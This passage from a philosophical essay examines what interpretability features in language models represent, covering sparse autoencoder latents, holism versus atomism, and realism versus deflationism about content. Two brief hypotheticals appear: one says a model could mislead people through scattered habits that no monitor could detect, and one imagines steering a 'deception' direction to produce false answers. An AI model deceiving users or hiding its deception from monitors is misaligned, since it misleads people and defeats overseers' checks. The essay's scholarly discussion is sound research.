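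Gurnee and colleagues found these latents in dictionaries of different sizes, which is some evidence on the other side because we would not expect this from the grid comparison. However, some of the latents split into versions for different line widths. The researchers regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but say the latents make the computation harder to follow by breaking it into many small pieces. Because a latent's activation rises and falls gradually, the two descriptions will often predict the same effects when researchers change the count. In those cases, there may be nothing further to find out about whether the model has ten contents or one quantity.

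The weekday circle gives the opposite result. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the network has seven stable states, a latent for each day describes it better than a continuous curve would.

Morgan argues that structural representations are no different from simple detectors when both are properly spelled out, and that even plants have structural representations. The counting latents partly support this, since each detects a range and together they make up the structure. But the heads that compare the count with the width use the structure to do something no single detector could, so the difference seems to lie in what uses the detectors.

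### The calendar or the words

The Tuesday point might represent the day or only the word, just as a response that helps to predict the word "horse" might represent the animal or only the word. Williams raises a similar problem for relations. The arrangement of colours inside a language model resembles their arrangement in human perception, but the way people use colour words in text might have much the same structure. The model may be relying on its match with the text, and the match with colours may be a side effect. The circle of months that Prieto and colleagues obtained from word co-occurrence raises the same worry.

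Counting characters avoids this problem, because line length is a property of the text. For days, colours and cities, Williams's answer depends on what the model's task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would still be the most likely word after "The capital of Poland is", so a model that produced it would predict the text correctly but get the geography wrong. After learning to predict text, many models are trained further on people's ratings of how honest and helpful their answers are, and in that training the truth of an answer affects the weights. Two models with the same arrangement of cities might therefore represent different things by it.

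Williams allows that a model trained only to predict text might still represent real places. He suggests testing this by changing the arrangement of activations in a layer, once to match the world better and once to match the statistics of the text. If the model relies on a representation of the world, the first change should improve its predictions more. The test needs cases in which the world and the text statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. For the weekday circle, researchers could look at Monday and Friday, which might often occur together in opening hours although they are three days apart.

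Two experiments come close to answering this question. Merullo and others found that adding one vector changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector often changed other countries to their capitals, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that processing can depend on a relation between activations. In 2023, Chen and others moved activations away from the true location of the city named in the prompt, and the models became worse at naming its country. But they scored the answers by truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text, and they did not test whether the activations matched word statistics instead of locations. Williams concludes that text-only models may represent things in the world, but that showing this will take more experiments.

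### Is the arrangement a vehicle of its own?

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that we should look for more than one kind of vehicle in these networks. Directions carry some content, and distances between activations carry other content. Distances can carry content because attention heads compute them and pass on the results. Recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, compress what they have read into one activation vector and have no operation that compares two word vectors. On Mallory's view, the distances between words in such a network would represent nothing, even if the words were arranged just as neatly.

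The heads that compare line length with line width fit this account well. But each head multiplies the activations by its own weights before comparing them, so the same two activations can be close for one head and far apart for another. The relation that carries content is the one a head computes, which may differ from the distance a researcher measures in activation space.

Maley holds that structural representation is just analogue representation, in which a magnitude in the representation goes up or down with a magnitude in the thing represented. In a thermometer, for example, a taller column represents a higher temperature. A photograph does this in more dimensions, since positions on the paper match positions in the scene and shades of grey match amounts of light. Maps and place cells fit the same description. The weekday circle would presumably be like a clock face with seven ticks,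 with the angle as the magnitude.

Mallory had defined both analogue and structural representation by a one-to-one match between vehicles and what they represent. He accepts one of Maley's corrections, that the mapping need only preserve order, since a thermometer that moves in steps of one degree gives the same height to many temperatures. He still distinguishes the two types, because a set of vehicles has an analogue format if its order mirrors an order in the world, but it provides structural representation only if some computation acts on the relations between the vehicles.

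If firing rates represent numbers of things, and similar rates represent similar numbers, a little noise in the rate causes only a small error. This is useful even if nothing ever compares two rates. Shea calls such a family of representations organised, which he distinguishes from structural representation, but under Maley's thesis it is already structural. The dispute is partly about words, and Maley says that the terminology is not the point. He also sets aside the question of what makes something a representation, and agrees that investigators have to look at downstream effects to answer it.

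Whether the weekday circle counts as a structural representation can depend on the definition. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* contrasts Shea's definition with a looser one that Gallistel gave in 1990, which requires a corresponding relation among the representations but doesn't require that relation to have content. On Gallistel's definition, seven points in calendar order are a structural representation of the week as long as each point represents a day. Shea's and Mallory's definitions also require the network to use the order.

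The stricter definition seems better for deciding what the arrangement represents, because it allows the arrangement to be wrong. Suppose training had put Thursday between Monday and Tuesday on the circle. If later layers added days by turning the circle, the model would give wrong answers, and Thursday's position would be an error. But if later layers only identified the day, every answer could still be right, and the order would not misrepresent anything.

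## Do features have their meanings one by one or only in relation to one another?

Relations among activations can add content to a layer, as when a language model compares the length of a line with its maximum width. Holists about meaning go further, claiming that a representation has its content only through its relations to others. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, mention an example from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. He thought the French "mouton" and the English "sheep" differ in value because English has a second word, "mutton", for the meat. If English lost "mutton", the value of "sheep" would change even though the animals stayed the same.

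Atomism is the opposite view, that each representation has its content independently of the rest. On this view a mind could have the concept DOG and no other. Fodor was an atomist, and his account of HORSE relies only on laws that connect HORSE with horses and other causes. According to a third view, decomposition, complex meanings consist of basic ones, as "bachelor" might consist of "unmarried" and "man". Decomposition does not explain where the basic meanings come from.

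If atomism is right, a researcher could label one feature direction correctly without looking at any other. If decomposition is right, it matters whether the direction is basic or compound. If holism is right, the correct label depends on what else the network represents.

### Meaning as a position

Paul Churchland developed a version of holism for neural networks in which a concept's meaning is its position in a space, and nearby concepts have similar meanings. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) discusses his example of a space for faces. Each axis stands for a property that affects how alike two faces look, such as nose width. Churchland drew three axes but thought people probably use at least twenty.

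Fodor and Lepore point out that closeness depends on the choice of axes. In a space of faces, if we replace the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, distances no longer predict which faces look alike. The axes also need contents of their own. If the redness axis represents redness because red things cause activity along it, then DOG could represent dogs in the same way, and its position in the space would not be needed to give it that content.

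Fodor and Lepore's third objection concerns comparisons between minds. Suppose Ann thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and Ben has never heard of Guadalajara. Ann's space has an axis that Ben's lacks, so there is no distance between a point in one and a point in the other. They regard this as the old problem of how people with different beliefs can share a concept.

Even within one space, closeness depends on how we measure it. Grindrod and colleagues give a toy model that represents each word by how many times it occurs near each of three other words.

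| Word | Near "paws" | Near "bark" | Near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

By straight-line distance, "cat" is closer to "bird" (66) than to "dog" (73), mainly because "dog" occurs so often near "bark". Cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors, gives 0.61 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". The cosine result is more sensible, but we judge that from what we already know about the words' meanings.

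### Comparing distances

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (1998) answered the third objection by ignoring the axes. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, they propose that two networks represent things alike if the distances among the points for those things follow the same pattern. Suppose a network with two units represents red as (0, 0), orange as (3, 0) and blue as (0, 4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. Another network, with three units, represents the same colours as (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 1), with distances of 6, 8 and 10. Each distance is twice the corresponding one in the first network, so the two sets have a correlation of 1.

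To test the method, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes, as if the networks were species with different eyes. Three codes gave measurements of light at different wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or overlapping bumps of activity. The fourth only numbered the samples, in an order that grouped them by colour. The researchers trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units but different starting weights.

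The correlations between hidden-layer distances were all above 0.87 for networks with the same code. They were above 0.8 for networks with different codes among the first three, and somewhat lower for pairs involving the fourth code. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with others that used the same code. The correlation between hidden-layer distances and input distances averaged only 0.23 for one code and 0.33 for another, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the inputs.

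This is good evidence that the number of units matters little, but weaker evidence that the input code matters little. The first three codes were already alike, with correlations of about 0.6 or more. The fourth was almost unrelated to them, and in the second experiment, networks that used a version of it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the others. Laakso and Cottrell thought the shorter training was the most likely reason.

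All the networks also learned the same five labels, and any two networks that put samples of each colour close together will agree to some extent. But Fodor and Lepore were asking about minds that have learned different things. They called this the collateral information problem, according to *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, an article on the dispute.

Fodor and Lepore also replied that the axes of a network's space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties, so similar neural states need not have similar contents. Suppose one person places ROCK on axes for hardness, colour and weight. Another uses the same three axes plus one for animacy, and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. They agree about rocks on the shared axes, but they hardly have the same concept.

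This example works against Churchland, who argued that one space could fit inside the other. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell, because the fourth axis would change the distances by bringing rocks closer to animals. But Laakso and Cottrell's method gives only a degree of similarity, and Fodor and Lepore think a theory of meaning needs more than that. For example, being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose.

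The method also relies on labelling each point with the input that produced it because, as with the weekday circle, distances alone don't show what the points stand for. An atomist could say that the link to the input gives each point its content and that the distances only describe the result.

Neuroscientists use a similar method to compare brains with models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) explain in *Representational Similarity Analysis* that it avoids having to match a model's units with the channels of a brain recording. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanisms. For example, if every red object in the test images is round and every blue one is square, a network that encodes only colour and one that encodes only shape can have the same distances between their representations of the images.

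### Features in more than one model

Matching single features across models raises the same problem as matching axes. A direction in one model has no cosine similarity with a direction in another model of a different width, but researchers can check whether two latents are active on the same text. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that similar latents appeared in different models. We would expect this if features have their contents one by one, but we would also expect it if holism is true, because models trained on similar text probably have similar neighbouring features. A better test would be to look for the same latent in two models that had learned very different things about related subjects.

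Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature as something that unifies many appearances of one thing. Their example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which responds to descriptions in different languages. This account seems atomist, since the descriptions are unified by their link to the bridge. But they add that a model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if this helps it predict text. The contrast with other bridges may therefore help explain why the latent exists, even if its content depends only on the link to the Golden Gate Bridge.

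Holism is often thought to make meaning too unstable for communication, because a change in one word's meaning would change the meanings of others. Grindrod and colleagues reply that a model's word vectors can all move without changing the distances between them, and that only changes in relative distance matter. They built two small language models from growing collections of text and found that relative distances did change, but words resisted change roughly in proportion to how frequently and consistently people used them. So holism doesn't imply that every new sentence noticeably changes every meaning.

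### Strips of paper

Sparse autoencoders seem to support decomposition. If the activation vector for "king" is a sum of directions for "masculine", "royal" and "leader", the meaning of "king" might consist of those three meanings. Its closeness to "queen" would then be only a consequence of those meanings.

Grindrod argues that rebuilding a vector from parts does not show that they are parts of its meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be interchangeable, so we could use a strip from one word to rebuild others. But a strip that fits both "king" and "kind" has nothing to do with what either word means.

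The analogy is convincing about reconstruction, but it leaves out the effects of changing a part. Replacing a strip can turn one word into another, but the change in meaning differs from word to word. If adding the "royal" direction changed "man" to "king" and "woman" to "queen", the effect would be consistent, as we would expect from a part of the meaning. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" was partly consistent in this way. Grindrod accepts that some features have causal effects and that their interpretability counts in favour of decomposition.

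He also argues that the features are too specific to be basic meanings. In a random sample of 25 latents from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the labels included salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries and pilot credentials. Even the most general latents in a Matryoshka dictionary included one for a kind of error handling in computer code and one for forms of the verb "to be".

He also examined the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, using the 2023 dictionary for a one-layer model. He chose the word because only four latents were noticeably active, which made it a favourable case for decomposition.

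| What the latent responds to | Activation, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| forms of "grow" | 45% |
| words that come before "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| verbs about the body | 8% |

The first latent accounts for most of the word's meaning, so the others don't add up to a definition. This is a fair objection to these dictionaries, but it doesn't show that the network has no basic meanings. The sparsity penalty can favour over-specific latents, as with red circles, and Grindrod mentions this effect himself. The labels were also machine-generated, and he found one of the four partly inaccurate.

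### Red without colour, and half of "royal"

Fodor had an older argument against decomposition, the residuum problem. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, we should be able to remove "coloured" and keep the rest. But nothing can have the rest without being coloured, so the rest doesn't seem to be a possible meaning. If the rest does pick out red by itself, "coloured" was redundant.

In a network, subtracting one feature's vector from another's always leaves a vector. Suppose a layer represents red as (1, 1, 0), green as (1, −0.5, 0.87), blue as (1, −0.5, −0.87) and things without a colour as (0, 0, 0). The first unit represents colour in general. Subtracting it from red leaves (0, 1, 0), which differs from what is left of green and blue, so the first unit is redundant for identifying red. It is still useful for detecting colour in general. Across the three colours, the second activations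 sum to zero, and so do the third, so no single ReLU unit that reads only these two activations can respond to all three colours while staying off for things without a colour. A unit that reads the first activation can do this easily.

So the charge of redundancy fails for this layer, but Fodor's other point still holds. If no input ever produces (0, 1, 0), and that vector never helped the network succeed, theories based on selection give it no content. It is part of the vehicle for red but has no meaning of its own. Other compounds divide more easily. If we remove "scientist" from the parts that Leask and colleagues found for "Einstein", "Germany" and "famous person" remain.

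Grindrod asks what it would mean for the "royal" feature to have half its usual activation in "king", since being royal doesn't seem to come in halves, but he leaves the question open. The answer probably depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(r − 0.4) and another computes ReLU(r − 0.6), where r is the activation of "royal" as a fraction of its usual value. When r is 0.5, only the first unit is active, so "king" would count as royal for one purpose and not for the other. If a later unit instead added r to other evidence used to select a word, 0.5 might mean something like "possibly royal".

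### One network of words and features

Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words. He proposes a single network in which each node is a word or a feature, and more similar nodes have stronger connections. Different models could then have the same meanings even if their spaces had different dimensions.

But this proposal depends on the same latents whose reliability he questions. If their number and specificity depend on the dictionary, the nodes depend on it too. Links that express only similarity also leave out asymmetric relations. For example, every king is royal, but not everyone royal is a king.

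Grindrod thinks the main difficulty is the number of features. Between any two directions in a continuous space there is a third, so there seem to be infinitely many features, and he doubts that a network of nodes could include them all. He answers that the space is at least partly discrete as far as meaning goes, since we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning systems.

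This is plausible, but it relies on intuitions about meaning, and experiments on the model would be better evidence. The weekday circle supports him, because the points between the days seem to have no content. The curve for counting characters is harder to fit into the network. A researcher could give it ten nodes or 150, and since the attention heads rotate the whole curve, their behavior gives no reason to prefer either number.

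### What holism would mean for one direction

Even if holism is true and a direction's content depends on its place among the other directions, that content could still be determinate. Similarly, whether someone is the middle child depends entirely on their siblings, but the question has a definite answer.

If features have meaning only in relation to one another, a feature's content could change while its direction stayed the same. Suppose a model has one direction for deceit, and further training adds a separate direction for deceit in fiction. The first might come to mean only real deceit, just as "sheep" means the animal and not its meat because English also has "mutton". To recheck the first direction's label after training, an atomist would look for a change in what activates it, but a holist would also have to check its neighbours.

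Holism would also make it a matter of degree whether two models have the same feature. Laakso and Cottrell's correlations fit this view well, but no particular value marks the point where two features have the same meaning.

The most serious difficulty for holism is deciding which other representations help determine a feature's content. If these are the latents of a particular dictionary, training a larger dictionary on the same network would change the content of a direction even though the network was the same. A holist can avoid this by counting only the differences that later layers respond to. Researchers would then need to find those differences by intervention before they could say what any one direction means.

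## Is the content in the network or in the interpreter's description?

The facts about a network settle which inputs produce each state and what each state does later, but they may fit more than one account of what the states represent. Realists about features think that training leaves a fact about which variables a network computes with, and that a good enough method would find them. Pluralists think that several ways of dividing a network into parts can be correct at once. Deflationists accept that the states are real but regard their content as a description that researchers choose for their own purposes. These views are partly about different things, since someone could be a realist about vehicles (the states that carry content) and a deflationist about the content itself.

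### Explanations inside the network

A network that handles new inputs correctly must have picked up regularities from its training data. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) infer that the network's computations contain an explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. They call an account of the network faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the activations there. Matching the outputs is not enough. One program might add 27 and 35 by adding the digits and carrying the 1, and another by counting up 35 steps from 27. Both give 62, but someone who described the first program as counting would get the intermediate steps wrong.

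This requirement excludes many false accounts, but it doesn't always identify the variables. The five-latent and six-latent dictionaries for coloured shapes both match the activations exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an account to share the network's causal structure, which would distinguish the two dictionaries, but researchers can check that only by intervening. The theorems Klindt and colleagues use leave a similar gap, because without the sparsity assumption they identify the space the variables lie in but not the axes.

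Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the interpreter matters too. Sparse autoencoders depend on assumptions about what features are like, and someone who chooses the TopK design also assumes that a feature's activation is rarely both small and important. The best account also depends on its purpose, because guaranteeing safety takes more precision than roughly steering a model. They cite a maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

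A realist can accept all of this. A road map and a geological map of the same island suit different people, and either can be wrong about the island. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, but realism doesn't depend on that conjecture, because a variable could have a definite role that nobody has a word for.

### The strong feature hypothesis

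A much stronger version of realism holds that a layer's activity consists entirely of feature directions, and that each direction stands for one thing people can understand on its own. If so, a complete catalogue of features would describe everything the network does, and a safety researcher could search it for dangerous entries. Few researchers would defend this view outright, but many rely on something like it when they rate a dictionary by how easily people can label its latents from examples.

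One problem is that some variables have no counterpart in the input or the output. Suppose a network repeats a step several times and counts the repetitions. The counter has a definite role, but the texts that activate it would probably not reveal that role, because its meaning depends on the procedure it belongs to. Even a latent that does relate to the text can have a more general role than its strongest examples suggest. It might help the network match verbs to singular or plural nouns, although its top examples all come from one narrow kind of sentence.

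It is also unclear what counts as a single content, because a network may not divide the world into the same categories as English. "Dog" could be a single content or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler or more complex than "dog".

Some of what a system knows may not be represented in any particular state. The chess program AlphaZero searches through many continuations before it chooses a move. It may choose one move because the positions after it scored better on average. Some state presumably records the choice, but no state has to represent the reason. Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. A language model could similarly mislead people through many separate habits, without any direction for deceit that a monitor could watch.

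These cases count against the catalogue, but they don't show that content is indeterminate. The counter has a definite content, something like "three repetitions so far". And where knowledge has no vehicle of its own, there is no vehicle whose content could be indeterminate.

### Several correct divisions

One latent can split into several as dictionaries grow, which looks like a failure only if we expect a single correct list of features. Williams and colleagues question that expectation because they think mechanisms have several levels, none of which is the only real one. On this view, a small dictionary with a latent for dogs and a large one with a latent for greyhounds could both be right.

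This works well where one description refines another, but less well where two descriptions contradict each other. In the imagined network that draws animals, an account based on giraffes and one based on fifty geometric variables predict different drawings when someone shortens the neck. Similarly, the latent for words beginning with S that stays inactive for "short" leaves out something the model registers, rather than describing it at another level.

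Williams and colleagues propose judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, the giraffe account does badly for anyone who wants to predict new drawings. A pluralist who applies the standard therefore agrees with the realist that some divisions are wrong. They disagree about whether exactly one division remains once the wrong ones are rejected, and nothing so far rules out two or three.

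### Content as a gloss

Pluralism of this kind concerns the parts of a network, whereas Frances Egan's deflationism concerns their content. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she holds that no special relation connects a mental state with what it is about, and that the same state could have had a different content or none. A scientific explanation of an ability such as seeing edges must describe the mathematical function the system computes, how the system computes it, and the normal environment, including which things reliably occur together with which internal states.

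Egan's example is the early visual system, which takes in light intensities at points in an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes from place to place. This helps an animal find edges because edges usually produce abrupt changes. When scientists add that a state represents an edge, they provide what Egan calls a gloss. In her view, the causal explanation is complete without the gloss, but the gloss lets scientists sort the state's occurrences into correct ones and mistakes, and it connects the computation with the ability they set out to explain.

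Egan applies this to the frog. A theorist may say that its state means "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining how it survives, and "small, dark, moving thing" when explaining how the mechanism works. None of these is the one true content. She would presumably say the same about the invented layer in which a car with a fish produces the pattern for a cat. Once we know the weights, the images and the outputs, it makes no difference to the explanation whether the error is in the pattern or in how the next layer uses it.

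In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Chirimuuta sees an advantage in letting scientists keep the ordinary language of meaning without having to find meaning among the physical facts. Keeping that language makes their theories easier to relate to human life.

Orlandi (2026), reviewing the book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds the argument from indeterminacy unpersuasive. We can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests alone decide what they represent. Some attributions of content are plainly worse than others. It also doesn't matter that the same state could have meant something else in another system. An aneroid barometer can measure altitude or tyre pressure, depending on where it is installed, but in each place it measures something definite.

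Orlandi also asks why a mathematical description of a system should succeed in predicting what it does. The realist answers that the system really computes with states that have content. Egan can answer that correlations between the system's states and its surroundings explain the success. Shea also appeals to correlations that explain success, but holds that they give states their content. Egan and Shea therefore disagree partly about whether to use the word "content". They also disagree about whether one correlation explains the success better than its rivals, as Shea needs, or whether the choice of correlation depends on the question being asked, as Egan says about the frog.

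### Finding vehicles without content

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object to Egan's view that vehicles are real but their content is optional. They argue that neuroscientists identify the two together, by looking for signals that vary with something in the experiment, such as a cue or a movement, and then adjusting their ideas of both the vehicle and its content. Researchers may start with the firing rate of one cell and end with the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole population. If content plays such a large part in identifying vehicles, it seems arbitrary to leave it out of the theory. Mace and Roskies expect Egan's position to turn into either pragmatism about both or realism about both.

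There is a stronger reply to Egan for artificial networks than for brains. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activations alone, without labels, and researchers can trace what those directions do because they know the network's weights exactly. This lets them find candidate vehicles before they know what any of them mean. However, they often choose the dictionary whose latents people or language models can label, so content partly determines which vehicles they report.

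Egan could add that a final theory need not include the way scientists made their discoveries. Mace and Roskies think this separates content from science in name only. Their objection seems strongest where nobody can state the theory without referring to content, as is often true of the brain at present. It is weaker for a small network in which researchers can calculate every step.

### Two kinds of face cell

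In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), Heemskerk argues that content can be part of an explanation by Egan's own standards. The content must help distinguish the states the theory describes, and a change in it must change the system. A natural relation, rather than the scientist's convenience, must also determine the content. Heemskerk thinks a 2017 study of macaque monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both requirements.

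Chang and Tsao described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as face width and eye height, and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each face cell behaved as if it multiplied these 50 numbers by 50 weights of its own and added up the results. Most cells in one area responded to shape, while those in another responded mainly to appearance. Both kinds compute the same function, a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that only their content distinguishes them.

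Egan could reply that different weights define different functions. Heemskerk answers that a list of weights explains nothing about recognising faces until we know which property of the face each weight applies to. Egan could then say that these properties belong to the facts about the environment, which her theory already includes. Heemskerk answers that far too many things in the environment occur together with a cell's activity. Faces usually appear with hands, for example, but hands don't help explain how the monkey recognises a face.

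Two limits within the system narrow the choice. A cell can't represent a difference that its inputs can't detect or that later cells can't decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but later neurons treat every rate above 50 as 50. A researcher with an electrode can tell blue from green, but the rest of the brain can't, so on Heemskerk's account the neuron doesn't represent the difference.

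Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells, but it is a hypothesis that the rest of the brain decodes the cells in the same way. They also defined shape precisely but left "face" as an everyday word, so Heemskerk concedes that calling these cells representations of faces is a gloss. Labels such as "deception" for directions in a language model are mostly everyday words too. By Heemskerk's standard, such a label would describe content only if researchers defined the property precisely enough to vary it in experiments and showed that later layers decode it.

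These limits do not settle every case. They favour "small, dark, moving thing" for the frog and "texture" for the fur unit, which is close to Neander's answer. But they give Millikan no reason to abandon hers. Heemskerk accepts some remaining indeterminacy, as long as the content is precise enough to test.

### One state with several contents

Hacohen and Vishne argue that interpreters help to determine the content of brain states. In the experiment with moving coloured dots, neuroscientists describe the same prefrontal activity as representing both motion and colour. But Hacohen and Vishne hold that representation is an exclusive relation, so that to represent one thing is to represent only that thing. A state that represents red is wrong about anything that isn't red. A state that represents "red or moving left" is right about a green thing moving left, so it can't also simply represent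 red. (They allow contents with "or" in them, as long as the state has no other content.)

Hacohen and Vishne compare representation to legal marriage, which, unlike friendship, is exclusive in most countries. Someone can have two legal spouses only if each marriage holds in a different country. Likewise, a state can have two contents only relative to two different things, such as two biological functions or two later uses. Both functions may be natural, but Hacohen and Vishne say that no natural fact singles out one without the other. Researchers single one out by focusing on it, so their focus is part of what gives the state each content.

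To test the premise about exclusivity, suppose two cells together encode motion and colour. The sum of their activities gives motion, and the first minus the second gives colour. The table shows what happens when an error adds 0.1 to both cells.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Motion (sum) | Colour (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| with the error | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

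After the error, the cells misrepresent the motion but still represent the colour correctly. If the pair had a single content, such as "motion 0.8 and colour 0.2", we could say only that it was wrong, so it is better to treat the sum and the difference as two vehicles. A single harbour flag could likewise indicate the wind by its colour and the tide by its height. On this view, each vehicle has exactly one content and the exclusivity premise is true, but it doesn't follow that anyone had to choose between the contents.

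Hacohen and Vishne would object that the whole population is a single physical vehicle. But one physical thing can have several properties with separate effects. If some later cells add the two activities while others subtract them, the sum and the difference have separate effects. Hacohen and Vishne's comparison with marriage also seems to support this, since a person with one spouse in each of two countries has both marriages even if nobody ever thinks about one country without the other.

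Superposition makes the separation less exact, because an error along one direction also changes the readings along directions that overlap with it. If the overlap is small, a later unit's threshold can filter out the change, so the directions can still have separate contents. With much larger overlaps, or many errors at once, the network could no longer misrepresent one property while reliably representing the other correctly.

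The argument is more convincing when a single reading seems to have several contents. In the frog, one state triggers one response, and "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" both help to explain why it snaps. No later cell responds to one of these contents without the other, so we can't assign them to separate vehicles. Either a theory of content determines which one the state represents, nothing does, or the answer depends on what someone is trying to explain.

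### Real patterns

Dennett's account of patterns, which he developed to explain what beliefs are, shows how a description can depend on someone's interests and still be right or wrong. In a blog post, Goedecke applies it to interpretability and asks what it means for a pattern to be in a brain or a model, rather than in the tool that finds it or the mind of the person looking.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody can devise it. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with six chequerboard images, each 65 kilobytes before compression. The image without noise compresses to 1 kilobyte. As noise increases, the compressed size rises to 19, 30, 46, 58 and then 65 kilobytes, when no pattern remains.

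Suppose a printer produces a chequerboard with a few stray dots. Someone who wants a board to play on can call it a chequerboard and ignore the dots, but someone repairing the printer needs a list of them. Their interests determine how much they treat as noise, but can't make the board striped. Horizontal stripes would match only half the squares, and listing the exceptions would take as much space as listing every square.

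Dennett contrasts his view with that of Fodor, who he thinks would accept a pattern as real only if a hidden process had produced it in a pure form that noise then partly covered. The hope of finding a list of clean features beneath the interference in a network is similar to Fodor's view. On Dennett's view, ten local latents and one curve could both be real patterns in how a language model counts characters, even if the model contains no purer version of either.

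The test is too easy to pass if we apply it only to activations. We can divide the same data into pattern and noise in countless ways, and some critics conclude that if any pattern is real, all of them must be. Some structure may also come from the text, so that even a network with random weights has activations that a dictionary can compress. And people may not understand a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also connect explanation with compression, point out that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original. A better test would also require a description to summarise what happens when researchers change the activations. The giraffe account would then need a long list of exceptions, unlike the account with fifty variables.

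Even so, a pattern need not have content. A chequerboard, for example, is not about anything. If we look for content by compression alone, the disjunction problem returns. Suppose the state HORSE occurs 10,000 times, 500 of them because of a cow in the dark. If we describe it as "horse, with exceptions", we need about 2,900 bits to list the exceptions. Adding "or a cow in the dark" takes a few words and removes the need for the list. Compression therefore favours the wider content, just as correlation did. Dennett's criterion can show that the parts of a network are real, but we still need a theory of content to determine which of their responses are errors.

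### What experiments could settle

Experiments could settle much of the dispute between realists and pluralists. If realists are right that there is one correct division into features, methods with different assumptions should increasingly agree on it as they improve, and changing the features they find should have the predicted effects. If pluralists are right, several divisions should each keep predicting the effects of changes, and researchers should be able to translate between them. The evidence so far is mixed. The latents that matter most tend to reappear from run to run, but the size of the dictionary still affects how finely it divides them.

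Deflationism is harder to test because a deflationist accepts all the causal facts. Suppose researchers found that increasing the "deception" direction made a model give false answers about chemistry. A realist would conclude that the direction represents an intention to mislead, while a deflationist would conclude only that "intention to mislead" is now the most useful label for what the direction does. Such results can still show how much choice an interpreter has. After the chemistry test, it would be hard to justify labelling the direction as merely the topic of deception, but "fur" and "texture" would both fit most test results for the fur unit.

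None of these positions fully explains content. A realist who found every variable in a network would still need a theory to determine whether one of them was about fur or texture, and a pluralist would need the same theory for each division. Deflationists avoid this by relying on the interpreter's purposes, but purposes have content too. Hacohen and Vishne limit their argument to the representations that neuroscientists describe, and leave open whether people's thoughts have content of their own. Egan extends hers to mental states in general, so the purposes that justify a gloss have content only under another gloss, and it is not clear where this regress ends. The problem is more obvious when a language model writes the labels for another model's latents. A deflationist would have to trace the labels' meaning to the people who wrote the training text or to those who read the labels.
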